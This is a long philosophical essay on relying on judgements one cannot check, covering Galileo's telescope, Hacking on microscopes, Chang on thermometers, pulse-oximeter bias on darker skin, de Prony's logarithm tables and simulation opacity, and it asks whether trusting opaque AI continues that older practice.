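# Outsourcing judgement to instruments, mathematics and teams, and whether relying on opaque AI reasoning continues that practice

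## What does it mean to rely on a judgement you cannot check?

Epistemic dependence means holding a belief while someone or something else holds the evidence for it. It arises through delegation, when a person lets a tool, a procedure, another person or a group settle a question and accepts the result without redoing the work. Patients do this with doctors, sailors with charts, and scientists with almost everything outside their own specialty. Scientists, doctors and officials have recently begun to delegate questions to AI systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, including the people who built them. Philosophers disagree about whether this continues the older practice or breaks with it, and the answer depends a good deal on what made the older practice reasonable.

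A nurse puts a thermometer under a patient's tongue, reads 38.9 °C and records a fever. The nurse could have felt the patient's forehead, but nobody can feel the difference between 38.2 °C and 38.9 °C by hand. This is delegated perception, in which an instrument responds to something in the world more finely than the senses do.

An engineer in 1950 has two long numbers to multiply. She looks up their logarithms in a printed table, adds them, and finds the number whose logarithm is the sum. The method works because log(ab) = log a + log b. For example, the logarithms of 2 and 3 are 0.30103 and 0.47712, which add up to 0.77815, the logarithm of 6. The engineer delegates calculation to whoever worked out the table, since she uses its entries without working them out again.

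When a physicist cites a value that a colleague measured in another laboratory, he relies on the colleague's judgement about which runs to discard because the apparatus was malfunctioning, how large an error to state, and when to stop collecting data.

In practice these overlap. The colleague's measurement includes instrument readings and sums, and it takes some judgement to call 38.9 °C a fever. But they differ in how they can be checked. The nurse can use another thermometer and the engineer can do the sum, while the physicist has to ask for the colleague's reasons and know enough to weigh them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on why people defer to AI systems that display their reasoning, makes a similar distinction. Patients treat clinicians as epistemic authorities, people whose training and experience put them in a better position to judge. Clocks, calculators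 and measuring instruments usually count only as aids that make a task more reliable.

### Epistemic opacity

None of these three people knows everything that happened between the question and the answer. The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of this condition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, "all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. An element is relevant if it bears on whether the result is right, so the behaviour of the thermometer's sensor is relevant but the colour of its case is not. Which elements are relevant can vary with the person. For example, one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to include.

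How opaque a process is, in this sense, depends on the person and the time. A thermometer that is opaque to the nurse is nearly transparent to its designer. The table becomes less opaque to the engineer if she spends a day recomputing the entries she used. San Pedro concludes in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, since it depends on a state of knowledge that can improve until nothing relevant remains hidden. Opacity can also increase over time. If a fire destroys the colleague's notebooks, the measurement becomes more opaque than when it first appeared. Software may also change while keeping the same name. *Update Opacity* (2026) examines users who cannot explain why an updated AI system now gives a different output for the same input.

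Humphreys used a stronger term, *essential* opacity, for opacity that no amount of study would remove. A process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) consider several readings of "impossible". If it means logically impossible, the definition covers too few processes, because there is no contradiction in a human being following a billion steps. A reading based on human essence needs an agreed account of that essence, which philosophers have lacked since Aristotle. Physical impossibility depends on which physical theory one adopts. Durán and Formanek settle on a common-sense reading, in which the limits are those of people with finite time, space and minds.

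They also distinguish two ways of failing to know the steps. A person may lack access to them, perhaps because a machine generates and discards them too fast. Or the person may have a complete record but be unable to survey it, meaning to check it all in the time available. A person can avoid both failures without following every physical detail. Someone who understands a half-adder, the small circuit that adds two binary digits, can treat its result as settled without tracing its insides again. A short program that prints a greeting is therefore not opaque to a person who knows the hardware, even though running it sets off many electrical events.

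By this standard, the logarithm table is opaque to most of its users but not essentially opaque, since a person could check at least any single entry. The same is true of the thermometer, because the nurse could learn how it works. Humphreys's example of essential opacity was the computer simulation, whose steps no person or group could in practice reproduce. Other philosophers dispute that simulations raise any new problem. Large neural networks, the basis of most current AI, are another example of essential opacity, though they differ from simulations in some ways.

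Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limitations of the people using them. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds Humphreys's definition of opacity too narrow, because a method can be hard to know and understand for reasons other than having too many steps to check.

### Reliance, trust and understanding

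If the thermometer reads two degrees too high and the colleague made up the data, the nurse and the physicist both end up with a false belief, but only the physicist has someone to blame. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), explains the difference by what a person depends on. Trusting someone means depending on their good will, while relying on them may involve no more than depending on their habits, their fears or their interest in making money. Kant's neighbours used his regular walks as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Baier writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust". After someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, for example, customers may go on buying there because they count on the shopkeeper's concern for profit and the poisoner's fear of the guards.

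Later philosophers often summarise Baier's distinction between trust and reliance by saying that people can betray trust but can only disappoint reliance. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier was more careful, writing that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down", which leaves room for breaches milder than betrayal. On either version, trust requires an agent whom others can hold responsible, which rules out trusting a thermometer.

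Baier adds that trusting someone with a thing usually means leaving them some discretion over how to look after it. This fits the physicist, who lets his colleague decide which runs to discard. The nurse leaves the thermometer no discretion, and any trust involved is in the people who made and tested it. According to Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, philosophers of science have understood instruments in general in roughly this way. A scientist may use a device she does not understand as long as someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. Similarly, people who cross a bridge trust its engineers and builders.

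Knowing that something is so also differs from understanding why. The nurse can know that the patient has a fever without knowing its cause, and that the thermometer is accurate without knowing how it works. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, recalls that alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone had the concept of pH, so they got the right answers without being able to explain them correctly. Someone who understands a result can also say what would have happened had things been different, which opacity tends to prevent. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) therefore separates the problem of whether to trust a result from the problem of what a scientist can learn from it. Solving the first need not solve the second. In a Crooked Timber blog essay, *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, the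 philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who compares AI proofs to a helicopter ride that reaches the destination without anyone getting to know the country in between.

### Grounds for relying on an opaque process

A person can justify relying on a judgement by inspecting the process behind it, as when an engineer recomputes an entry or a physicist visits the laboratory and reads the notebooks. Inspection shows why a result is right, and so where the same method might go wrong. But it is slow, and a full inspection is impossible when the process is essentially opaque.

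The alternative to checking how results are produced is evidence that they are right. For example, a technician compares the thermometer with a reference instrument, or thousands of engineers use the table for decades and their bridges stand. Durán and Formanek use this kind of evidence to answer Humphreys. They argue that when nobody can follow all the steps, confidence has to come from "procedures external to the simulation itself". They name four sources: verification and validation (roughly, testing whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results fit the world), robustness analysis (testing whether a result survives changes in the assumptions), the history of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They call their position computational reliabilism, after the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs.

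Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the general idea but think reliability belongs to the device and its reader together, rather than to the device alone. Their example is a rescue robot whose screen shows the label "door, 100%". A novice concludes that there is certainly a door, while a user who knows the software's limits withholds judgement. The output is the same, but only the second user forms beliefs reliably. The nurse likewise has to know that hot tea just before an oral temperature reading will spoil it. Schmidt and Blatt also argue that how often a source must be right depends on the harm an error would do.

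They add that responsible users need reasons to think a system is reliable, and that for most users the most important source of such reasons is certification, meaning checks made by other people. The nurse, for example, has never compared the thermometer with anything. People usually rely on others to check a delegated result, so even someone who relies on an instrument purely for its accuracy is probably trusting a person as well.

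### Institutions and other minds

Opacity is older than computers, and Schliesser's essay does not claim that it is special to AI. Human minds are often opaque to one another, and people cannot access much of what happens in their own brains. Governments face the same problem on a large scale. Schliesser finds it in Rousseau's Third Discourse of 1755, where a sovereign who cannot survey a whole people has to appoint officials, and then cannot survey the officials either. Inspectors and censuses reduce the problem, but they also add new layers that someone has to watch. Schliesser's follow-up, *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), applies this to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and argues that they intensify an old problem of government rather than create a new kind.

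Readers challenged the follow-up essay from opposite sides. Kenny Easwaran thought much of the opacity in relying on language models was the same kind as in relying on human experts, and Schliesser agreed. Another reader remarked that he did not know how his refrigerator worked either. The reply was that when an ordinary device fails, the relevant experts can usually trace the cause, whether or not the owner understands it. D. S. Battistoli made a related objection about bureaucracies. A ruler can send an auditor to find out why an office acted as it did, and although witnesses lie and forget, the reasons remain discoverable in principle. As far as anyone knows, no auditor could do this for the output of a language model, though Schliesser did not rule out that one might in future.

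Battistoli's contrast is real, but it somewhat overstates how transparent human thinking is. Koskinen, who is critical of comparing AI to colleagues, grants that researchers' thinking is not fully transparent even to themselves. To compensate, researchers must document their work so that others can go back over it.

### The continuity and discontinuity views

On the continuity view, relying on opaque AI needs no new kind of justification. People have always been able to rely reasonably on a process they could not follow, provided that honest, competent people had gathered good evidence that it gives right results in the conditions where it is used. *Of opaque oracles*, an article in *Synthese*, offers AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, as a case that meets this standard. Nobody can list everything it learned in training, but researchers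 can establish by experiment how reliable it is for a given use. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, compares the user of certain opaque systems to a layperson who successfully relies on an expert without being able to follow the expert's reasoning. Science would lose a great deal by demanding more than this. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, denies that researchers must fully understand a tool to take responsibility for it. Peters's later reply, *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), adds that conclusions from evidence carry some risk of error even when only humans are involved.

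Defenders of the discontinuity view hold that the old justifications for relying on instruments, mathematics and teams do not apply to opaque AI. Koskinen argues that whatever was opaque to one scientist used to be clear to another, who could answer for it, and that no scientist can do this for essentially opaque AI. Litmus does not fit this history well, because for centuries nobody understood it. Duede's version accounts for litmus better. On this version, litmus and thermometers are reliable because a steady physical process ties the reading to the world, whether or not anyone can explain it. A table or a simulation is reliable because its makers knew the principles it applies, and an expert is reliable because the expert has good reasons. A trained neural network has no such physical tie to the thing it describes, nobody can state the principles it has learned, and it does not hold reasons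 as an expert does. Duede still thinks scientists can have good grounds for relying on such networks, but argues that these grounds are new and that philosophers have yet to work them out.

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten argue in *Philosophy & Technology* that a doctor who relies on an opaque AI system does not gain knowledge from it, even with evidence that the system is reliable. On their view, the doctor's belief could easily have been false, given what the doctor knows, so if it is true, it is true by luck, and a lucky true belief is not knowledge. Someone who thinks that relying on AI continues past practice will ask why the same argument does not apply to a nurse who relies on a thermometer. Their argument shows a break with the past only if an AI output could more easily be wrong, given what its user knows, than a thermometer reading could.

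Koskinen and *Of opaque oracles* are closer than one would expect from their labels, since both require a responsible person somewhere in the process. Koskinen requires that person to understand how the result came about, while *Of opaque oracles* requires only that they have tested the system properly.

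## Why did people come to believe telescopes, microscopes and thermometers?

In January 1610 Galileo Galilei turned a telescope on Jupiter and found four points of light that changed position around the planet from night to night. He concluded that they were moons and announced them in March in a short book, *Sidereus Nuncius* ("The Starry Messenger"). Within nine months his claims had won general acceptance, even though nobody could yet explain properly how the telescope formed its image. Johannes Kepler published the first good account of how lenses do this in 1611, and the exact law by which light bends on entering glass did not appear in print until 1637.

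### The moons of Jupiter

Users could check a telescope on land without any theory. In August 1609 Galileo demonstrated one to the Venetian authorities, who saw ships through it two hours or more before they were visible to the naked eye. A sceptic could confirm a sighting by waiting for the ship to come in. Tests like this have a ground truth, a correct answer that someone can establish without the instrument.

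Nobody could travel to Jupiter to check what the telescope showed. To trust it for moons as well as ships, Galileo had to assume that light and lenses behave the same way for objects in the heavens as for those on earth, but the Aristotelian physics of the time held that the heavens consist of a different kind of matter. Martin Horky, assistant to the Bologna astronomer Giovanni Magini, saw Galileo demonstrate the telescope in April 1610 and wrote to Kepler that it worked miracles on earthly objects but showed stars in the sky that were not there.

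In *Galileo's telescopes*, the historian David Wootton describes Galileo's growing alarm that summer. Galileo had offered philosophers and mathematicians in five Italian cities the chance to look through a telescope. Some refused, including his friend Cremonini, the highest-paid academic in Italy, and others looked but could not see what he was talking about.

Many of these failures have ordinary explanations. Galileo warned his readers that they would need a good 20-power telescope, and most of those in circulation were much weaker. Even Kepler, who worked for the Holy Roman Emperor, had only ten-power instruments and a 20-power one with a dim, blurred image. The field of view was also very narrow, about 15 arc-minutes according to the American Physical Society, or a quarter of the full Moon. An observer's pulse and breathing could shake the tube enough to spoil the view. Magini had poor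 eyesight. For about two months, Jupiter appeared too close to the Sun for anyone to observe its moons. Still, a doubter could fairly complain that Galileo could blame every failure on somebody else's telescope or eyes.

Other people answered this complaint when they began to see the moons through telescopes of their own. According to the historian Mario Biagioli's *Replication or Monopoly?*, the first was Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant with no particular background in astronomy or optics, who built a telescope and saw the moons in May. Kepler saw them in late August and early September, through a telescope that Galileo had sent to the Elector of Cologne. Thomas Harriot followed in England in October. The Jesuit mathematicians in Rome began to see them in November, using telescopes that Santini had sent or that they had built themselves. Their senior member, Christopher Clavius, was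 at first unsure whether the moons were planets, but confirmed them in a letter to Galileo on 17 December.

Galileo had given these observers very little help. Biagioli argues that he feared competitors more than sceptics. He sent good telescopes to princes and cardinals, who would not compete with him for discoveries, and kept quiet about how he ground his lenses. When Kepler begged for an instrument, Galileo made excuses. His secrecy probably made the observers' eventual agreement better evidence. If they had all used telescopes from one workshop, the same defect might have misled them all. But their telescopes came from different workshops, and one of the Jesuits' magnified 34 times, somewhat more than any Galileo had made by then.

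The philosopher Paul Feyerabend doubted that the evidence was enough. In *Against Method* (1975) he pointed out that people looking at a distant tower through a telescope could discount the blur and coloured fringes because they already knew what towers look like, but nobody knew what to discount in the sky. In Biagioli's summary of Feyerabend's account, Galileo needed propaganda and extra assumptions to win people over, and the observations became unproblematic only once people had new ways of interpreting them.

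Feyerabend's argument fits the Moon, which supplied most of his evidence, better than it fits Jupiter. To see mountains on the Moon, an observer has to read light and dark patches as relief. Harriot looked at the Moon through a telescope some months before Galileo, and some historians think he saw only a spotted disc until he read Galileo's book. The moons of Jupiter needed less interpretation. On 20 September Santini saw all four to the east of the planet, and three days later he saw one on one side and three on the other. A flaw in the lens would have appeared wherever he pointed the telescope, and would not have circled one planet on a regular schedule. Observers could also agree with Galileo about the moons without sharing his cosmology, as Clavius did while still believing that the Sun moves round the Earth.

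### Seeing with a microscope

Early microscopes were less trustworthy than telescopes, and for a long time people trusted them less. In "Microscopes", a chapter of *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking recalls that Xavier Bichat, a founder of the study of living tissues, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory in 1800. Simple lenses smear a point of light and focus red and blue in different places, so much of what people saw was artefacts, features that come from the instrument or from the preparation of the specimen. As late as the 1860s, microscopists were seriously debating whether certain globules, which turned out to be artefacts, belonged to living material.

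Hacking denies that people came to believe microscopes mainly because of optical theory. In 1873 Ernst Abbe showed that a microscope forms its image through diffraction, the spreading of light waves as they pass through fine structures, and not simply by bending rays, as earlier users had assumed. Yet those users had been right about much of what they saw. Users of the field emission microscope later explained its pictures of large molecules first as a kind of shadow and then as an effect of diffraction, and they believed the pictures under both theories.

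Hacking thinks the conviction came from practice, and his main example is from his own first experience in a laboratory. An electron microscope shows small dots in blood platelets, which biologists call dense bodies. The dots might have been parts of the cell or artefacts of the electron microscope. Researchers fixed slices of platelet to a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with the electron microscope. They then prepared striking examples for a fluorescence microscope, which picks up light that a stained specimen gives off. The same dots appeared in the same arrangement in the same square, such as the one marked P, in both pictures. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove that the dots were artefacts, but he changed his mind after looking at the finished pictures for five minutes.

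The reasoning depends on the two instruments going wrong for different reasons. Suppose each had a one in ten chance of falsely producing this pattern of dots. The chance of both doing so would be one in a hundred if their errors had unrelated causes, but could be as high as one in ten if the errors had a common cause. Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost nothing physically in common, so Hacking thinks it would be "a preposterous coincidence" for both to produce the same false picture time after time.

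Hacking also gives weight to being able to act on what one sees. A biologist injecting fluid into part of a cell watches a glass needle go through the cell wall, then sees the fluid ooze from its tip as she turns a screw on the bench. If the image showed the wall in the wrong place, she would soon find out. Hacking does not regard any of this as conclusive. Someone who sees a dark patch on a hot road stay in one place from several angles may still be wrong to conclude that it is a puddle.

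Bas van Fraassen thinks that scientists may use microscopes without believing in the things they seem to show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* sets out his general view that accepting a scientific theory means believing only that it is empirically adequate, that is, that its claims about observable things are true. He counts things as observable only if humans can observe them without instruments. The moons of Jupiter qualify because people could go there and look, but a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, does not because nobody can shrink to its size to look at it.

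Van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, compares microscope images with rainbows and reflections, which he calls "public hallucinations". Several people can see a rainbow and a camera can record it, but there is no arch in the sky, and the rainbow moves when the observer does. Some public hallucinations are pictures of real things. People know that a reflection in a pond is a picture of a tree because they can look at both and work out how they line up. With a paramecium they have only the image, so they can assume that it matches something on the slide but cannot observe the match. Van Fraassen sees nothing irrational in declining to assume it. Feser (2026), a defender of realism, replies that a microscope differs in important ways from a reflecting pond. He mentions seeing books through his martini glass, though less clearly where it still held liquid.

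Hacking's best answer to van Fraassen is the lettered grid. Its makers draw it large, in ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. Almost any kind of microscope then shows the letters they drew. People seem to know what is under the lens because they put it there. But Hacking also says he knows the manufacturing process is reliable because microscopes confirm the results, and whether microscopes can be trusted is the point in dispute. *Ground Truth and Virtual Reality* (Seager 1995) describes van Fraassen's reply to Hacking as "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying", and much the same seems right about the grid. People can watch the letters shrink until they are too small to see. An agnostic has to start doubting the process at exactly that size, although nothing about the process changes there.

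The disagreement has less bearing on whether people can rely on a microscope than on what they can claim to know from it. A pathologist who agrees with van Fraassen can still use a slide to predict which patients will fall ill, since illness is observable, but she has to be more modest about what she claims to know of the cells.

### The thermometer's circle

With thermometers there was no equivalent of waiting for the ship to come in. Hasok Chang sets out the difficulty in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Someone fills a glass tube with mercury, marks its level in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, and divides the distance between the marks into a hundred equal steps. If V is the volume of the mercury, the reading is

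t = 100 × (V − V₀) / (V₁₀₀ − V₀),

where V₀ and V₁₀₀ are the volumes at the two marks. This gives the true temperature only if mercury expands evenly, by the same amount for every degree. To test whether it does, an experimenter has to compare its volume with the temperature at many points in between, which takes a thermometer that she already trusts. Another mercury thermometer would assume the answer, and an alcohol thermometer would assume the same thing about alcohol.

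The choice of fluid makes a large difference to a thermometer's reading. Chang reproduces nineteenth-century figures for thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water, which all give the same readings at 0 and at 100. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing hot and cold water. Equal weights of water at 0 and 100 degrees should produce a mixture at 50, and he found that mercury thermometers came closest to the expected values. However, this method assumes that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat whether the water is cold or hot, and checking that assumption requires a thermometer.

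In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without knowing the true temperature or relying on any theory of heat. A body cannot have two temperatures at once, so thermometers of the same type should agree with one another in the same bath, even if their makers used slightly different materials. Regnault called this property comparability. If thermometers of one type disagree, some of them must be wrong.

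Regnault made mercury thermometers from different kinds of glass. They agreed at 0 and 100 degrees, where he had calibrated them, but above 300 degrees their readings differed by several degrees because each kind of glass expands differently as it warms. Air thermometers agreed much more closely, and their readings hardly changed when he varied the density of the air. Air expands about twenty times as much as mercury for the same warming, so the expansion of the glass affects the reading far less.

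The test can rule out a type of thermometer but can't prove that one is accurate, because all air thermometers could share an error and still agree perfectly. Regnault showed that air thermometers gave consistent readings where mercury ones did not, but he never showed that air expands evenly. He could also count on a steady physical process connecting warmth to volume, the kind of link that Duede thinks trained neural networks lack.

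Chang sees a longer pattern, in which people first accepted crude instruments because the readings roughly agreed with sensations of hot and cold. Later they used the instruments to correct the sensations, as when lukewarm water feels hot to someone with cold hands. Later still, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) defined temperature through the theory of heat, and physicists used his definition to make small corrections to the air thermometer. Each step relied on the previous one and could also expose mistakes in it. *Measurement under uncertainty* (2025) describes an emerging consensus among philosophers that measurements get their special authority from the theories behind them. Regnault's work suggests that an instrument can gain much of that authority before the theory is developed.

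### Calibration and the experimenter's regress

Regnault could start from ice and boiling water, which everyone agreed a working thermometer should tell apart. Researchers looking for something new may not even agree on what a working instrument would show. The sociologist Harry Collins made this argument in *Changing Order* (1985), using the case of the physicist Joseph Weber. In 1969 Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, faint ripples in space, with large aluminium bars. Other groups built their own bars and found nothing.

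Either Weber was wrong or the other groups had built poor detectors. A good detector gives a signal if strong enough gravitational waves are reaching the earth, and no signal if they are not. But physicists need a good detector to find out whether such waves are reaching the earth. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. He argued that experiments alone could not break it, and that physicists ended the dispute partly through judgements about people, such as whose work to take seriously. Galileo and Horky could have been caught in the same circle if Galileo had counted a telescope as good only when it showed Jupiter's moons.

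Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of science, replied that experimenters can often break the circle by calibration, which means giving the instrument a known signal in place of the unknown one and checking that it responds correctly. For example, before using a spectrometer, a device that separates light by wavelength, on an unknown gas, experimenters can check that it finds the familiar lines of hydrogen. The gravitational-wave groups fed pulses of known energy into their bars. The method of analysis that Weber's critics favoured picked up these pulses much better than his did.

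Collins's answer was that a pulse is a fair substitute for a gravitational wave only if both affect the bar in the same way, and whether they do was part of the dispute. Weber argued that real waves had a different shape, which his method was better at finding. Franklin accepts that calibration alone did not settle the case. The critics also ran Weber's method on their own data and still found nothing, and they discovered an error in his computer program. Weber had also reported matching signals from two detectors whose records were about four hours apart because of a mistake about time zones.

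These findings counted against Weber whether or not gravitational waves existed, so physicists could use them without knowing the right answer in advance. To that extent, Franklin's argument is stronger. But Collins was right that calibration always involves a judgement that the known cases are enough like the unknown ones. People can get that judgement wrong even when the device is familiar and there is no scientific controversy.

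### Pulse oximeters and darker skin

A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and shines red and infrared light through it to estimate what percentage of the haemoglobin in the blood is carrying oxygen. Haemoglobin absorbs the two kinds of light in different proportions depending on whether it is carrying oxygen, so the ratio of red to infrared absorption changes with the oxygen level. Manufacturers calibrate the device to convert this ratio into a percentage. Volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers compare the ratio with the oxygen level in samples of their arterial blood. Manufacturers originally developed the technology on groups that were not racially diverse.

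Hospital records later showed that oximeters missed low oxygen levels more often in Black patients than in White patients. One comparison used oximeter readings and arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes of each other at the University of Michigan Hospital from January to July 2020. When the oximeter read between 92 and 96 per cent, the blood test showed a true level below 88 per cent in 11.7 per cent of measurements from Black patients and 3.6 per cent of those from White patients. In intensive care records from 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, the figures were 17.0 per cent for Black patients and 6.2 per cent for White patients.

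Race is only a rough guide to skin colour, so *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) measured skin tone on the backs of patients' hands with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that records the colour of reflected light. The researchers studied 903 critically ill adults in 24 English intensive care units and deliberately recruited more people with darker skin. Each patient wore up to two of five fingertip oximeter models that the National Health Service had given to people with covid-19 to use at home. Staff noted the readings, immediately took a sample of arterial blood and measured its oxygen level with a laboratory-grade machine. This produced 11,018 pairs of readings.

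At the same true oxygen level, the oximeters read on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin. Even this small difference matters because patients at home were using fixed thresholds. The guidance was to seek medical help if the reading was 94 or lower. Martin and colleagues counted how often the oximeter read above 94 when the true level was 92 or lower. Depending on the model, this happened in 1.2 to 26.9 per cent of cases for lighter skin and 7.6 to 62.2 per cent for darker skin. But false alarms were less common in patients with darker skin. At high oxygen levels the devices tended to read too low, so the upward shift could make them more accurate.

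The patients were sicker than people at home, and poor circulation in their fingers may have made the errors worse. The results also do not apply directly to the more expensive oximeters that hospitals use. Even so, they show how a device could pass its official test and still give many of its users inaccurate readings. The international standard requires observations from only ten people and has no requirement about skin tone. It also measures accuracy with a single number, the root mean square error, √(b² + s²), where b is the average error and s is the random scatter. If the scatter is 3 points, an average error of 1.5 points raises the total only from 3 to about 3.4, but the same shift can push many readings over a threshold.

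The experimenter's regress didn't prevent anyone from finding this out, because a blood test gives the right answer without measuring through skin. Comparing oximeters with one another, as Regnault compared thermometers, would have helped much less, because all five models gave higher readings for darker skin. The models work on the same physical principle, so their agreement is less convincing than that of Hacking's two microscopes, which used different physical principles. The manufacturers had measured the devices' errors properly, but on people who differed from many later users in a way that affected the reading. AI researchers call this problem distribution shift.

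Doctors had early warnings that pulse oximeters were less reliable for Black patients. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* cites a 1990 study by Jubran and Tobin in which a reading of 92 per cent reliably indicated enough oxygen in White patients, but a reading of 95 per cent was needed to indicate the same in Black patients. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a 2024 review, concludes that undetected low oxygen is likely more common in Black patients and that patients who have it tend to do worse, but finds too few comparable studies to draw firm conclusions about the consequences.

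In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that manufacturers test oximeters on at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones. The draft guidance would still accept a 1.5-point difference between light and dark skin, the upper end of what Martin and colleagues found. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finishing it was a second-tier priority for the agency in the coming year.

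## Why trust a calculation or a formula over a person?

A thermometer responds to warmth, whereas a calculation only turns symbols into other symbols, and the person doing it need not think about what they stand for. The philosopher and mathematician Leibniz, in *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684), called this "blind or symbolic thinking". His example is a chiliagon, a polygon with a thousand equal sides. People reason about it with the words "side", "equal" and "thousand", remembering that they know what the words mean and could explain them if they had to. He thought people do this in algebra, in arithmetic and almost everywhere else, because nobody can keep all the parts of a complex idea in mind at once.

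Blind thinking can go wrong without anyone noticing. For example, the phrase "the fastest motion" seems to make sense but contains a contradiction. Suppose a wheel turns with the fastest motion. If someone lengthened one of its spokes beyond the rim, the tip of the spoke would move faster than the rim, which contradicts the assumption. A person who used the phrase without examining it might draw conclusions from it for years without seeing the problem.

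Leibniz looked to logical form for reliability. Each line of a correct calculation follows from earlier lines by a rule, so if the starting assumptions are true, the result is true too. Because the rules do not depend on what the symbols mean, someone who doesn't know their meaning can apply them. Leibniz designed a machine to do some of this work.

### De Prony's logarithm tables

In 1793 the French government asked the engineer Gaspard de Prony to produce the most accurate logarithmic and trigonometric tables ever made. France was adopting decimal units, including a right angle of 100 degrees, which made the old trigonometric tables inconvenient. De Prony later recalled that he had opened Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* at the chapter on pin-making and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way, by dividing the labour.

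Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, describes three groups of workers. Five or six distinguished mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulas and decided how many digits to use. The second group, who knew calculus, worked out the starting values, prepared the calculation sheets and checked them when they came back. The third and largest group only added and subtracted. De Prony gave different figures for its size, from 60 to 200, but the pay records suggest 20 or 25 at most. According to a popular story, they were hairdressers who had lost their aristocratic customers in the Revolution, but Roegel thinks this may have been true of only two or three.

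The third group needed no further mathematics because they used the method of differences. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 have gaps of 3, 5 and 7 between them, and the gaps grow by 2 each time. Anyone who knows this can continue the list by addition alone. The next gap is 7 + 2 = 9, so the next square is 16 + 9 = 25. Logarithms are less regular, but if you take the differences between the differences several times, the last ones hardly change within a short stretch of the table. A mathematician can treat them as constant and work out how much error this causes. De Prony's workers typically filled in 200 lines this way before starting again from a fresh value.

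Small errors in the starting numbers grow quickly. If the second difference is constant but wrong by e, the entry after n lines is wrong by e × n(n − 1)/2, or 19,900e after 200 lines. The sheets therefore included extra digits for the differences, though the person adding the columns did not have to know why.

Two teams did all the computing separately. If their results differed, at least one had made a mistake, and somebody redid the work until the two copies matched. The workers could also check the last value in each stretch against the next starting value, which the second group had calculated directly.

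This caught slips in addition, because two people rarely make the same slip in the same place. It was much worse at catching mistakes that both teams had inherited. Roegel finds that when one of the surviving manuscripts has a wrong entry, the other almost certainly has the same error. He also quotes Dionysius Lardner, who wrote in 1834 that de Prony had seen three or more people work separately and reach the same wrong number. Unlike Hacking's two microscopes, the teams could easily go wrong for the same reason.

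Accurate tables can also mislead people who rely on them too much. De Prony aimed for 12 correct decimal places. His table gives the logarithm of 26,188 as 4.41810233225014, while the true value is 4.418102332249959..., so his figure is correct to 12 places. But rounding it to 10 places gives a last digit of 3, when it should be 2. In 1858 the engineer Pierre-Alexandre Lefort used de Prony's tables to check a seventeenth-century table and wrongly corrected its entry for 26,188, which was already right.

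### Does computer simulation need a new theory of knowledge?

No single person had done all of de Prony's sums, but a patient group could have checked every one, which no group could do for a computer simulation. Humphreys argues that simulations therefore call for a new epistemology, or theory of knowledge. Philosophers had always assumed that humans carry out and assess science. In a growing number of fields, he thinks, machines are now the better authorities, and people have to evaluate methods "that transcend our own abilities". He accepts that large scientific teams already do work that no one member fully understands, but thinks the opacity of a simulation has a very different source.

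Humphreys calls it a fantasy to say that a person with enough time could still do the calculation by hand. A weather model that takes a million years to run can't be used to forecast the weather, whatever it could do in principle.

Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, argue that simulations raise few new problems. They separate verification, which asks whether the computer has solved the equations correctly, from validation, which asks whether the equations represent the real system well enough. Verification is a matter for mathematics, and scientists have always had to validate models they solve with pencil and paper. For example, people can solve the equation for an ordinary pendulum exactly, but they need a computer if the arm has a hinge in the middle. The symbols for angle and momentum mean the same in both cases, so Frigg and Reiss see no new problem about how the equation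 relates to the pendulum. Humphreys replies that something has changed, because an exact solution would let people see how the model leads to its result.

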